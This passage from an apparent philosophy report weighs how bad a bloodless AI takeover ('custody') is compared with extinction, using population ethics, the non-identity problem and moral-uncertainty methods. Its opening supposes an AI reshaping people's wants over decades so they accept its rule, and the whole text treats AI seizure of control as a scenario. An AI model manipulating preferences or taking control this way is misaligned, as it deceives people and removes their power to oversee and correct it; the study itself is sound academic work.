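Over decades, an AI could teach people not to mind who runs the world. Wants that shrink to fit what people can get are called adaptive preferences. If we measure people's wants after the AI has changed them, custody can satisfy all of them and L falls to 0. The AI might also need fewer resources to change people's wants than to give them what they originally wanted.

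Using the wants people had before the takeover prevents this. Scheffler describes an all-powerful being who offers people facing the end of humanity either a real future or a drug that makes them falsely believe in one. He expects they wouldn't regard the two as equally good. That drug changes beliefs rather than wants, but someone who cares about self-government would presumably also refuse a drug that removed the wish for it. Scheffler suggests a reason when he says that holding a value includes being committed to its persistence.

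Judging custody only by what people wanted beforehand ignores that people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. After fifty years of fair treatment, someone might realise that they had wanted human control only as protection against tyranny. Their contentment would then be a reason to rate custody more highly. Human schools and advertisers also shape what people want, so influence alone can't disqualify a want.

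Consent is a better test than timing. Greenblatt uses informed consent to decide whether rewiring someone's brain counts as killing them, and Gloor allows for goals that "don't mind" changing in specific ways. We could count a new want if the person had accurate information and would have agreed beforehand to how their wants changed. In custody, though, the AI controls much of the information people get, so even they might be unable to tell whether their new wants pass this test.

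### Rare wishes and common ones

Some people badly want humanity to settle the galaxy, and custody on Earth would prevent that as completely as extinction would. Suppose they make up 1% of the population, or 80 million people, and everyone else has the wants in the table. If each person gets 100 points however intense their wishes are, L would rise only from 0.23 to about 0.24, even if custody were worthless to all 80 million.

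Suppose the enthusiasts get extra points for space on top of the usual 100. Each would need 5,400 extra points to raise L to a half, which means wanting space settlement 54 times as much as everything else in the table combined. Someone with those wants would accept a 98% chance of losing their life, family, culture and say in the future for a 2% chance of keeping all of it and also settling the galaxy. Few people would take that gamble, and most of those who speak enthusiastically about space would refuse it too.

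Giving everyone the same number of points stops a few people with extreme wishes from outweighing billions who want safety for their families, but it also ignores real differences in how much people care. Either way, L is high on a preference-based view only if wishes for cosmic expansion are far more common or far stronger than they seem, or if ordinary people care mostly about human control.

### What citizens would pay

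Governments already estimate, in money, how strongly people want some things. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley use those methods to argue that the United States should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They avoid arguing from the value of future generations, partly because that argument could justify extreme sacrifices that voters would reject.

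Shulman and Thornley start from what Americans pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. They use the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, $7 million per life saved, which is equivalent to paying $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying. They propose about $400 billion of work over ten years and assume that it cuts by at least 0.1 percentage points the risk of a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people. That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion when discounted at 7% a year. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the work is worth its cost even if only they count.

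Custody in which fewer than 5 billion people die is not a catastrophe by this definition. A project that turned extinction into bloodless custody would get as much credit for saving lives as one that kept humans in control. L is therefore 0 for bloodless custody in the basic calculation. This doesn't undermine the argument for spending the money, since work that stops AI takeovers also prevents the deaths they would cause. But the calculation would be a poor guide to choosing between safety measures that prevent takeovers and measures that only make them less deadly.

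Shulman and Thornley's approach can include the missing wants by adding what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. The US Justice Department has already counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year for refuges that help civilisation recover after a disaster, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year on them. It could also count what Americans would pay to keep humans in control of the future.

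At $7 million per life, avoiding a 0.1 percentage point chance of their own death is worth $7,000 to the average American. Staying alive has 40 of the 100 points in the table. If those weights were typical, avoiding the same chance of extinction would be worth $17,500 in total, and avoiding the same chance of bloodless custody would be worth $4,025. The basic calculation includes $7,000 of the first sum and none of the second. For L to reach 0.9, people would have to be willing to pay $15,750 to avoid that chance of custody, even though they and their families would survive it.

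Shulman and Thornley don't estimate what people would pay to avoid custody, and asking them might not give a stable answer. In one survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction rose from 23% to 50% after a prompt to consider the long-term consequences. Willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so a billionaire who wants to settle Mars can offer more than villagers who want to govern themselves, even if the villagers care more.

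## Descendants born under AI custody

If custody lasts for a billion years, nearly everyone who lives under it will be born after the takeover. In the earlier examples, they number 10^16, more than a million times the present population. Extinction would prevent all of these lives, so a person-affecting view that could count them would give a much stronger reason to prefer custody.

To see what the descendants add, suppose that the takeover kills nobody and that people already alive do as well under the AI as they would have in freedom. If only people already alive count, L is 0. Each descendant lives for 100 years, but each year is a tenth worse than a free person's, so a life in custody is worth 90 good years. Ada, a descendant born in 2150, has two children and work she likes, but no say in anything important.

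### Why Ada could not have been born free

Ada would not have been better off if humans had kept control, because she would never have existed. A person comes from one particular egg and sperm, and a delay of less than a second can change which sperm reaches the egg. A takeover would change when people come home and whom they meet, which would soon change almost every conception in the world. Parfit points out that most people would never have existed if their parents' lives had gone even slightly differently before the conception. These differences spread over time, and *Infinite utility* (2021) treats it as plausible that any two futures eventually have no individuals in common.

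This creates what Parfit called the non-identity problem. In one of his cases, Clare can conceive a child now, who will have a disease and die at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, her child has a life worth living and would not have existed had she waited, so it is hard to say whom she has treated badly.

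On a narrow person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists in it, and never existing is neither better nor worse for anyone. On this view, Ada's good life gives no reason to prefer custody to extinction, since extinction would not have been worse for her. She also has no grounds to complain that she was not born free, since custody is not worse for her than a future without her.

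The second result holds no matter how poor her life is, as long as it is worth living. An AI could keep everyone now alive in comfort and give all later generations lives barely worth living, and L would still be 0.

Some philosophers accept conclusions like this. David Boonin argues that cases such as Clare's mislead us because when a person has low welfare, someone has usually made them worse off, and we assume the same in cases where nobody has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* replies that people who clearly distinguish low welfare from being made worse off still think the choices are wrong.

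### Existence as a benefit

Parfit proposed a different answer in the paper he submitted the day before he died. He argued that existing can be good for a person even though it isn't better for them than never existing. If Sam already exists and we fill his life with pain, we harm him. Parfit argued that creating Sam with a life full of pain is just as bad for him, even though he wouldn't have been better off if we hadn't created him. He saw no good reason to accept that being created can be bad for someone but deny that it can be good for them.

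On his wide person-affecting principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. This gives two rankings that the narrow view can't. Custody ranks above extinction, because custody gives Ada and the others good lives, and below a human-directed future, which would give better lives to other people.

The difficulty arises if the total benefit is what matters. In that case, 10^16 lives in custody are worth 9 × 10^17 good years and 10^32 free lives are worth 10^34, so L is 1 − 9 × 10^−17, practically the same as on the total view. Parfit once rejected this version of the principle because he thought it restated the total view in person-affecting terms and so also led to the Repugnant Conclusion.

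In 2017 Parfit combined it with a second principle, that an outcome is also in one way better if it benefits each person more. He thought a million people at welfare 1,000 would be better than 100 billion at welfare 1, although the second group has 100 times the total welfare. By similar reasoning, a small paradise under AI rule might be better than a galaxy of free people whose lives are barely worth living. But in Ada's case free people are both more numerous and better off, so a human-directed future is better by both principles. Parfit gave no weights for the two principles, so L has no definite value. It could be far below 1 if benefits to each person mattered much more than the total.

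### A child conceived to be a slave

Other philosophers try to find a complaint for Ada without counting existence as a benefit. The closest precedent to her situation is in Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals*. A wealthy man pays a couple $50,000 to sign a binding contract to conceive a child and give it to him at birth as a slave. The child's life is worth living, and without the contract the couple would almost certainly have conceived a different child. The contract is therefore not worse for the child, but it is still outrageous.

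Custody needn't involve forced labour, so Ada is not a slave in the ordinary sense. But an AI that arranges births under its own permanent rule resembles the couple in arranging the births and the buyer in controlling the people born.

The couple sign before the child exists, while the buyer goes on owning her afterwards. He could free her tomorrow without changing who she is, so keeping her is straightforwardly worse for her. Likewise, even a narrow view lets Ada complain that the AI doesn't hand back power during her lifetime. She can't make this complaint against the takeover itself, since without it she would never have existed. Her complaint therefore makes custody worse than an outcome in which the AI later gives up control, but not worse than H.

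**Rights.** James Woodward argues that an act can violate someone's rights and still leave them better off. If an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone aboard, the agent has still wronged Smith. David Velleman holds that children have a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that they don't waive it by being glad to be alive. If living under a ruler that nobody can remove isn't good enough, the AI violates Ada's right by arranging her birth.

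That is a reason to call custody worse than a human-directed future. It also counts against custody in the comparison with extinction, because after extinction nobody is born into such circumstances. Custody can still rank higher because extinction kills eight billion people, violating their rights. But if violations add up, 10^16 lesser violations might outweigh those killings.

Parfit doubted that a person still has such a right if she is glad of the act that violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the case to that of an unconscious patient who needs heart surgery, whose consent the surgeon can presume. Ada might well waive her right if the alternative was never existing, but it is harder to presume that she would accept everything the AI does later.

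A second objection concerns her parents. Suppose a couple are slaves who cannot escape, and any child they have will be a slave too. If every child has a right not to be born into slavery, the couple wrong their child by having it, which is hard to believe. Parents under AI custody are in much the same position.

One way to excuse both sets of parents is to focus on exploitation. Kavka's couple take unfair advantage of their child, and the enslaved couple don't. But this may also excuse the AI, because an AI that spares humans out of faint kindness gives up resources and gets almost nothing from Ada. The charge would fit much better against an AI that bred people for work or experiments.

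Seana Shiffrin argues that an act can harm people without making them worse off overall. A gold bar dropped from the sky as a gift harms you if it hits you on the head, even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. Elizabeth Harman similarly counts causing pain, disease, disability or death as harm, whatever the alternative was.

Powerlessness is not on Harman's list, so a comfortable life in custody would harm Ada mainly in ways that free people also suffer, such as illness and death. If we add up only these harms, a human-directed future is far worse than custody because it contains 10^16 times as many people. The harms to descendants would also be a reason to prefer extinction to custody. Counting the good in people's lives as well would avoid both results, but that treats existence as a benefit, as Parfit did.

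Some harm-based accounts instead use a threshold, so that creating someone harms them if their life falls below a normal standard. Ada's life is probably above today's standard and below that of free people in 2150. If the 2150 standard applies, custody harms her but a human-directed future doesn't harm its people, which gives the right ranking of K and H. Such an account still gives no reason, for her sake, to prefer custody to extinction.

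### Matching people by role

Someone might say that Clare's impatience is worse for "her child", meaning whichever child she has. Caspar Hare and others have developed this idea into a solution to the non-identity problem. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, Meacham matches different people across outcomes as counterparts. In *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?*, Wolf goes further and argues that the same child could have been born either healthy or with a genetic impairment, so one child isn't replaced by another.

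*Infinite utility* uses time of birth as the role. Ada's match is then a free woman born at the same moment in 2150, who has 100 good years to Ada's 90. Custody is therefore ten good years worse than freedom for the person in that role. But extinction leaves nobody in the role, so Ada's life still gives no reason to prefer custody to extinction.

Suppose we judge each outcome by adding up how far the people in it fall short of their best-off matches in the available outcomes. Everyone alive at the takeover would lose 40 good years in extinction, and each descendant in custody would fall ten years short of a free match. Strangely, custody would then count as worse than extinction once there were more than four descendants for each person alive at the takeover.

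| Outcome | Shortfall if H is possible | Shortfall if H is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | – |
| K | 10^17 good years | 0 |
| E | 320 billion good years | 320 billion good years |

Custody is over 300,000 times as bad as extinction while humans can still prevent the takeover, but clearly better than extinction once they can't. Greaves's objection to necessitarianism applies here too, since it is hard to see why losing the option to prevent the takeover should reverse the ranking of custody and extinction.

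Parfit worried that matching doesn't explain what the couple, or here the AI, has done to the actual child. Ada could fairly ask why it should matter to her that someone else would have been happier in her place. The matches also become more arbitrary over time. Wolf's account may work for a baby conceived a week after the takeover, but Ada's grandparents might never have met in a free world.

Roberts, who defends a person-affecting view, tries to give Ada a complaint without a stand-in. Before the takeover, Ada's chance of existing was tiny under either AI custody or human control. The same egg and sperm could in principle have met in a free world, where she would have had a better life. On this reasoning, custody makes her worse off than she could have been, so custody is worse than H. The reasoning gives no similar grounds for ranking custody above extinction, because Roberts doesn't count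 losses in outcomes where the person never exists. The argument is more convincing for Kavka's couple, who could have conceived at the same moment without signing anything, than for Ada, whose birth depends on who met whom over a century of AI rule.

### Thornley's dilemma

In *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views*, Thornley (posting as EJT, 2024) argues that both kinds of person-affecting view fail. These views are about what people may do, and they permit but never require us to create a happy person when nobody else is affected. "Wide" therefore has a weaker sense here than in Parfit's principle. Someone with a wide view may create neither of two possible people, but if they create one, it must be the happier one.

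1. If you must create either Amy at welfare 1 or Bobby at welfare 100, a narrow view permits either choice and a wide view requires Bobby.
2. Now add the option of creating both at welfare 10. A narrow view must do at least one of three things. It can permit Amy alone, although the new option is better for her and adds only a good life. It can permit both at 10, although this is much worse for Bobby and only adds a mediocre life. Or it can permit only Bobby, in which case adding an option that nobody may choose has made it wrong to choose Amy.
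3. Suppose instead that you decide about Amy first and Bobby later. A wide view permits you to create Amy, and permits you not to create Bobby, when each choice stands alone. Whether you may do both must then depend on whether you make the choices together or on what you chose in the past.
4. These implications are all implausible.
5. So we should reject both narrow and wide views.

Under AI custody, the second choice might come centuries after the first. Suppose survivors have children in custody, and the AI later offers to let the group settle another planet as free people. If past choices matter, the group might be required to have free descendants there because it had unfree ones earlier, whereas a group that had stayed childless would have no such obligation.

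The best reply is that what people may do depends on which options are still open. Once Amy exists, only Bobby's existence remains undecided. Any mistake lay in creating her without also committing to create him, if that was possible. This dependence on past choices is less odd than it seems, since past choices affect present duties elsewhere, as when someone has made a promise. But we owe it to someone to keep a promise, and the commitment to create Bobby does nothing for Amy. If the commitment is for Bobby's sake, his existence seems to matter for his sake even when nobody has considered creating Amy.

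Defenders of a narrow view can also reply by accepting that adding a bad option may change which of the other options are permissible, as some philosophers do in response to the impossibility theorems. However, neither reply helps with descendants under custody, because both leave people free to create nobody.

Thornley also presents an argument by Tomi Francis that creating happy people makes the world better. It involves 100 existing people and ten billion possible ones:

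| Outcome | Existing people | Extra people |
|---|---|---|
| No extra people | 40 | – |
| Everyone equal | 41 | 41 |
| Extra people very happy | 40 | 100 |

The second outcome seems better than the first, since existing people gain and the newcomers have good lives. The third seems better than the second, since 100 people lose a little and ten billion gain a lot. If so, the third is better than the first, even though it only adds ten billion happy people. Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that the second outcome is no longer better than the first once the third is available, because choosing it would then be unfair to the newcomers. Thornley finds this unconvincing, since the newcomers in the second outcome would be as well off as everyone else.

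### Whether people who never exist can have claims

Finneron-Burns argues that we can wrong only people who exist at some time, because nobody bears the burden of never existing. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. On their account, Ada's claim comes from the outcome in which she exists and is glad to be alive. Someone who prevents her birth ignores that claim, even though she will never exist to complain.

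They also question whether road safety planning shows that people are neutral about new lives. Planners may ignore the descendants of the people they save because they can't predict how the descendants' lives will go. When the purpose is to improve future lives, as in genetic screening, people do count the unborn.

Finneron-Burns worries that claims to existence would make everyday activities wrong, since nearly everything we do prevents someone from being born. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that such claims can carry less weight than those of people who exist anyway. They conclude only that contractualists may recognise claims to existence, and accept that rejecting such claims is also legitimate.

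If Ada has a claim to custody rather than extinction, each person who would have lived in a free future has a claim to that future rather than custody. Contractualists usually compare objections person by person instead of adding them up. Ada's claim to exist is then nearly as strong as a free person's, and a human-directed future is preferable only because free lives are somewhat better. But this approach also doesn't allow the claims of the 10^16 descendants to be added up into a large gain.

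Giving existence less weight can cause trouble when we rank outcomes. Parfit illustrates this with three outcomes, in which the numbers are ages at death:

| Outcome | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 80 | Never exists |
| Second | 80 | Never exists | 60 |
| Third | Never exists | 60 | 80 |

Tom gains 20 years if we move from the first outcome to the second. Replacing Dick with Harry loses 20 years, but those count for less because neither exists in both outcomes. The second is therefore better than the first. By the same reasoning, the third is better than the second and the first is better than the third, so the ranking is circular. Parfit thought that, when deciding what to do, people might still be right to favour those who already exist, much as parents favour their own children, but that this doesn't make the outcome better.

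The circle doesn't arise here, because people alive at the takeover exist in all three outcomes, while each later person exists in only one. We can therefore consistently give later people's years less weight than those of people now alive. All the generations born in custody, including Ada's, would together matter as much as sparing everyone alive at the takeover if each of their good years counted for about 4 × 10^−7 of an existing person's. But at that weight the free descendants still count for vastly more, so L is practically 1.

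A discount heavy enough to bring L down to a half would make all 10^16 lives in custody together count for as much as about 15 minutes of one existing person's life. The conflict disappears if free humans would have stayed on Earth in the same numbers, since L is then about 0.1 without a discount. But if they would have settled space, descendants can be a large gain from custody only on a wide view that adds up the benefits of existing. Such a view gives far more weight to the free people who will never be born than to the descendants in custody.

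## Acting when unsure which view is right

A funder can follow all of these arguments and still not know whether custody is nearly as bad as extinction, as on the total view, or about a third as bad, as on presentism. Suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover and accepts Greenblatt's guess that a takeover has a 25% chance of ending in extinction. She can fund one of two projects. Option A cuts the chance of a takeover from 30% to 29%. Option B cuts the chance that a takeover ends in extinction from 25% to 15%.

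With the loss from extinction set at 1 on each view, a takeover has an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.75L, so A is worth 0.01 × (0.25 + 0.75L). B turns extinction into custody in 3% of all cases (a tenth of 30%), so it is worth 0.03 × (1 − L).

| View | L | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, if free humans would settle space | Almost 1 | 0.010 | 3 × 10^−18 |
| Presentism, with ordinary lifespans | 0.35 | 0.0051 | 0.0195 |

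B is better on any view with an L below 0.73. A presentist who expects free humans to cure ageing has an L of 0.97, so they would choose A. A total utilitarian who expects free humans to stay on Earth would choose B. Our funder is split between the two views in the table, with a credence (degree of belief) of 60% in presentism and 40% in the total view.

### Following the most credible view

The simplest rule is to act on the view with the highest credence. Here that view is presentism, which favours option B. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, reject this rule because its result depends on how people count theories. Suppose the funder notices that presentism comes in three versions, which weigh distant years of life differently, and gives each version 20% credence. All three favour B, but the total view now has the highest credence, at 40%, so under the rule she would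 switch to A.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have tried to fix this by counting two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. But few theories are that similar. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone who is 98% sure that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, but splits that 98% equally among 98 slightly different versions of the idea. Each version gets 1%, so her favourite theory is utilitarianism, at 2%, and she has to follow it even when all 98 versions disagree with it.

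She could instead choose the option most likely to be right. That is B, at 60%, however finely she divides presentism. But this rule ignores how much is at stake. If an option is slightly better on a view in which she has 51% credence and gravely wrong on one in which she has 49%, she would still choose it under this rule. The rule also excludes hedging. Splitting the money between A and B is second best on both views, so it has no chance of being the right option, but it may still be sensible.

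### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating moral uncertainty like other kinds of uncertainty. They call the strength of the reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. They multiply each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

We can assign probabilities to moral theories even though a true one presumably couldn't have been false, just as we can to mathematical claims. For example, someone with no time to work out the thousandth digit of pi should pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays $1 if the digit is a 7.

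With the numbers in the table, A scores 0.4 × 0.010 + 0.6 × 0.0051, or about 0.0071. B scores 0.6 × 0.0195, or 0.0117, so the funder should choose B. The two options tie at about 41% credence in presentism, and below that A scores higher.

But this calculation assumes that extinction is equally bad on both views. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, describe a more natural way to compare them. The total view and presentism agree about what is good for a person and disagree only about which people count, so we can give a good year for someone now alive the same value on both views. By the report's earlier figures, extinction loses 10^34 good years on the total view and 320 billion on presentism.

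| View | A, in good years | B, in good years |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10^32 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Presentism | 1.6 billion | 6.2 billion |

On this scale, the funder should choose A unless her credence in the total view is below about one in 20 billion trillion. Nearly all of B's expected value now comes from the total view too, because B protects the survivors' descendants. If A weren't available, she should fund B on either view, though B would be worth far more on the total view.

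### Greaves and Ord's result

Greaves and Ord show that this happens in a wide range of cases. They consider someone with some credence in the total view and the rest spread over average, variable-value and person-affecting views. Once the number of possible future people is large enough, the option with the highest expected value is the one that is best on the total view. This holds however small the person's credence in the total view, and for any fixed way of comparing the theories' scales.

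The proof depends on which quantities have a limit. Suppose an action makes everyone alive slightly better off but adds a small risk of extinction. On presentism, only the gain to existing people matters, and it stays the same however many people might come later. On the average view, adding more future people can change the average only by a limited amount. On the total view, the expected loss grows in proportion to the number of people who might never live, so if that number is large enough, the loss outweighs any fixed advantage on the other side. The same reasoning applies to a costly programme of space settlement.

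Greaves and Ord use deliberately modest figures to argue that real populations are large enough. They suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with seven billion people per century, and that everyone alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000. This sacrifice saves 700 million lives in expectation and gives up well-being equivalent to seven million lives, so the net benefit on the total view is 99 times the loss on a person-affecting view. Anyone whose credence in the total view is more than about 1% of their credence in the person-affecting view should therefore make the sacrifice. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) gives 10^16 future lives as a typical lower-end estimate, which would lower the required ratio of credences to about one in 14,000.

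These figures are about extinction, however. For an Earth-bound humanity that would live equally well in custody, both views favour B. The funder faces a dilemma only if free humans would settle space. Suppose they do so as in Greaves and Ord's second example of space settlement: 100,000 planets, each settled for 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. That adds the equivalent of 7 × 10^16 lives on Earth, compared with 7 × 10^13 on Earth itself. If custody preserves only the lives on Earth, A beats B for anyone with a credence in the total view above about one in 15 million. The result therefore doesn't depend on the figure of 10^34 years.

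Greaves and Ord find that if someone gives credence to both the total view and critical-level views, these merge into a single critical-level view, so the total view does not quite prevail. A person with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 50 should rank options as if they had 50% credence in a critical level of 10. Custody with lives at welfare 30 is worse than extinction if the critical level is 50, but at the merged level of 10, those lives count in custody's favour.

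A view can avoid being outweighed only if its preference for the opposite option keeps growing with the population. Greaves and Ord doubt that any serious rival meets this condition. But Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, points out that asymmetric views are unbounded too. These views count only the miserable future lives, so a larger free population can only make A look worse. How much this helps asymmetric views depends on how common misery is. If one future life in a hundred is miserable, and as bad as the others are good, an asymmetric view needs about 98 times the credence of the total view to outweigh it.

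### Giving each view an equal say

A funder who dislikes this result could rescale the two views so that neither dominates merely because of its units. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best available option as equally good and every theory's worst as equally bad, an approach called range normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the theories' variance, which measures how widely each theory's values are spread around their average.

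The variance method divides the options' values on each view by their standard deviation (the square root of the variance). On the total view, A, B and doing nothing have values of 0.010, practically 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0047. On presentism, their values are 0.0051, 0.0195 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.0083. A therefore beats B by 2.12 standard deviations on the total view, and B beats A by 1.74 on presentism. A and B tie when credence in presentism is 2.12/(2.12 + 1.74), or about 55%.

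Range gives a different answer, and so does applying either method to the outcomes H, K and E instead of the options.

| How the views are scaled | Credence in presentism at which A and B tie |
|---|---|
| A good year for an existing person counts equally | All but about 5 × 10^−23 |
| Equal range from H to E | 41% |
| Equal variance across H, K and E | 38% |
| Equal range across A, B and doing nothing | 58% |
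| Equal variance across A, B and doing nothing | 55% |
| Equal range or variance across A and B alone | 50% |

MacAskill and colleagues argue for equalising theories' variance because equalising their range favours theories that sort everything into two groups. In their example, someone has 99% credence in a utilitarian view on which the stakes can go as high as ten billion lives, and 1% in an absolute ban on lying. Equalising the ranges makes one lie as bad as forcing ten billion people to live in agony, so she mustn't lie to a murderer even to save her family. The total view partly fits this two-group pattern here, with H at the top and both K and E at the bottom, so switching from range to variance gives presentism slightly more influence.

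The choice between scaling over outcomes and scaling over options matters more than the choice between range and variance. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively favour using the options actually available, because nobody can survey every conceivable option. They accept that removing an option nobody would pick can then change the decision. If the funder has 52% credence in presentism, for example, equal variance implies that she should choose A if she could also do nothing, and B if she couldn't. It is hard to believe that the right way to spend money on AI risk depends on whether she could have spent nothing.

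These methods may also not suit this pair of views. MacAskill and colleagues intend equal variance for theories that have no common unit. They think two theories can rank everything alike and still differ in how much is at stake. For example, someone who decides that letting people die is as bad as killing them might conclude either that failing to donate is far worse than she had thought or that killing is less bad. Rescaling would erase the difference between these conclusions. They think the value of people now alive is the natural common unit for total utilitarianism and a view that counts only people who already exist, and they accept that total utilitarianism will then swamp the other view.

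They compare this to the time before the first atomic test when the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had checked, that possibility dominated any calculation of whether to go ahead. Nobody would have concluded that the end of the world was less bad than it seemed just to keep it from dominating the calculation.

I find this convincing as far as it goes.

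A presentist could reply that a year of an existing person's life is worth more than the total view says. But it would have to be worth about 10^22 times as much to make the funder indifferent between A and B, and few presentists believe anything close to that.

### Fanaticism

Without rescaling, a view with very little credence can determine a decision if the stakes on it are high enough, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. Infinite stakes break the method. If lying is infinitely wrong on some theory, any credence in that theory rules out every lie. And an option's expected choiceworthiness is undefined, because there is always some chance that it is infinitely right and some chance that it is infinitely wrong.

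MacAskill and colleagues reply that ordinary decisions face the same problem, since nobody can be certain that churchgoers won't go to an infinitely good heaven. They expect whatever solves the problem for ordinary decisions to solve it for moral theories too. Their reply is fair, but nobody has found a solution yet.

The total view involves finite stakes, and Greaves and Ord think following it is more like buying insurance than like handing a wallet to a stranger who promises unlimited rewards by magic. People sensibly insure their homes against events with a probability well under 1%. Greaves and Ord argue that every rival theory does so badly that an honest enquirer should have at least about 1% credence in the total view or something close to it. Someone with that credence who chooses A isn't betting on an absurdly small chance. But the method also favours A at a credence of one in a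 billion billion, and it provides no reason to set a cutoff anywhere in between. Greaves and Ord don't think it unreasonable to reject the method because of such results, but they say anyone who does so needs an alternative.

### Views on which outcomes are incomparable

Greaves and Ord leave out theories on which some outcomes are incomparable, and these theories can cause a different kind of takeover. Someone might have 99% credence in presentism and 1% in the critical-range view discussed earlier, with a range from 0 to 70. They could combine the two views by counting one option as better than another only if its expected value is higher at every critical level in the range.

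On the critical-range view, 10^16 descendants at welfare 60 are worth anything from +6 × 10^17 to −10^17 units. Multiplying by the 1% credence and by the 3% of cases in which B makes a difference leaves a range from about +2 × 10^14 to −3 × 10^13. The benefit to existing people, at 30 units for each life saved, is under five billion. So B is no longer better than doing nothing, even for someone 99% sure that it is. (A is unaffected, because free lives at welfare 80 are above the whole range.)

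MacAskill and colleagues call this infectious incomparability. They propose treating the filled-in versions of such a theory as having no common unit with other theories, and equalising variances. This works here because the gap between A and the other two options is so large on the critical-range view that rescaling almost eliminates the gap between B and doing nothing. B then comes out ahead because presentism favours it. But a funder who compares presentism with the total view in years of life would have to explain why she can't compare it with the critical-range view in the same way.

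### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Another approach avoids common units. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining that moral theories send delegates to a parliament, in proportion to our credence in each theory. He called this "a kind of metaphor" and didn't think it exactly correct. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, turn it into a procedure. The delegates first negotiate, and may trade votes or propose new options. They then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In fact the option with the most votes wins, but because the delegates don't know this, even a large majority has a reason to bargain.

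The funder's parliament has 60 presentists and 40 totalists. If they can't agree, they expect a 60% chance of B and a 40% chance of A. Suppose someone proposes splitting the grant, and half the money buys 70% of each project's effect because the cheapest work comes first. The chance of takeover then falls to 29.3%, and the chance of extinction given takeover to 18%.

| Result | Value on the total view | Value on presentism |
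|---|---|---|
| 60% chance of B, 40% chance of A | 0.0040 | 0.0138 |
| Half the money to each | 0.0070 | 0.0169 |

Both groups do better with the split, so all 100 delegates vote for it and both projects get funded. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, with a year of life as the common unit, would still put all the funding into A.

The bargain depends on diminishing returns. If half the money bought exactly half of each effect, both groups would value giving 40% of it to A almost the same as the lottery. Newberry and Ord claim that a parliament can also reach compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness would never recommend, because they are worth less than a weighted average of the two extremes. But if delegates care only about expected value, at least one group would prefer the lottery to such a compromise, so the claim holds only if delegates especially want to avoid the worst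 results.

Bostrom remarks that the person-affecting stance could be one caucus in a moral parliament. This suggests reading the 97% threshold in his work on the timing of superintelligence as only that caucus's starting position in a negotiation, where totalists would bargain for a long delay.

A parliament resists fanaticism because a theory doesn't get more delegates when its stakes are higher. This also has a drawback. With 1% credence, the total view gets one delegate in 100 and hardly affects the choice between A and B, however many lives are at stake on that view. If the parliament considers many decisions together, the delegate can do better by giving up its vote on hospitals, schools and pensions in return for some money for A.

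Voting on decisions one at a time can also lead to inconsistent choices. Suppose the funder adds mosquito nets as a third project, and a third of her delegates rank the projects A, B, nets; a third rank them B, nets, A; and a third rank them nets, A, B. In separate votes, two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to nets, and two thirds prefer nets to A. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a major defect. A single vote on every decision of a lifetime would remove it, but nobody could work out what the delegates would agree to.

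## Existential catastrophe defined as lost potential

Writers on AI risk can avoid choosing between the total view and presentism by using the term "existential catastrophe", which usually covers both custody and extinction. Custody can qualify even if nobody dies, because the standard definitions are based on the loss of what humanity could have become.

### From Bostrom to Ord

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out Earth's intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether those people can recover. For a single person, he counted a lifetime prison sentence as "terminal", along with death and permanent severe brain injury, because it radically reduces the person's potential to live the life they aspire to. An existential risk is a terminal risk for all humankind,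 and AI custody resembles a life sentence for the whole species.

Bostrom's list of dangers includes badly programmed superintelligence twice. He calls the result a "bang" if it annihilates humankind and a "shriek" if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals. In a shriek, some form of posthuman life exists but achieves very little of what was possible and desirable.

In 2013 Bostrom changed the second half of the definition to "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". By "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life, and by "intelligent" he meant able to develop language, science, technology and cumulative culture. An AI that kills every human and builds its own civilisation has that ability, so humanity in this sense hasn't gone extinct. As with custody, the killing therefore counts as an existential catastrophe because the AI's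 future falls far short of what was possible. Bostrom calls such a shortfall "flawed realization", and one of his examples is a rich civilisation of machines that aren't conscious.

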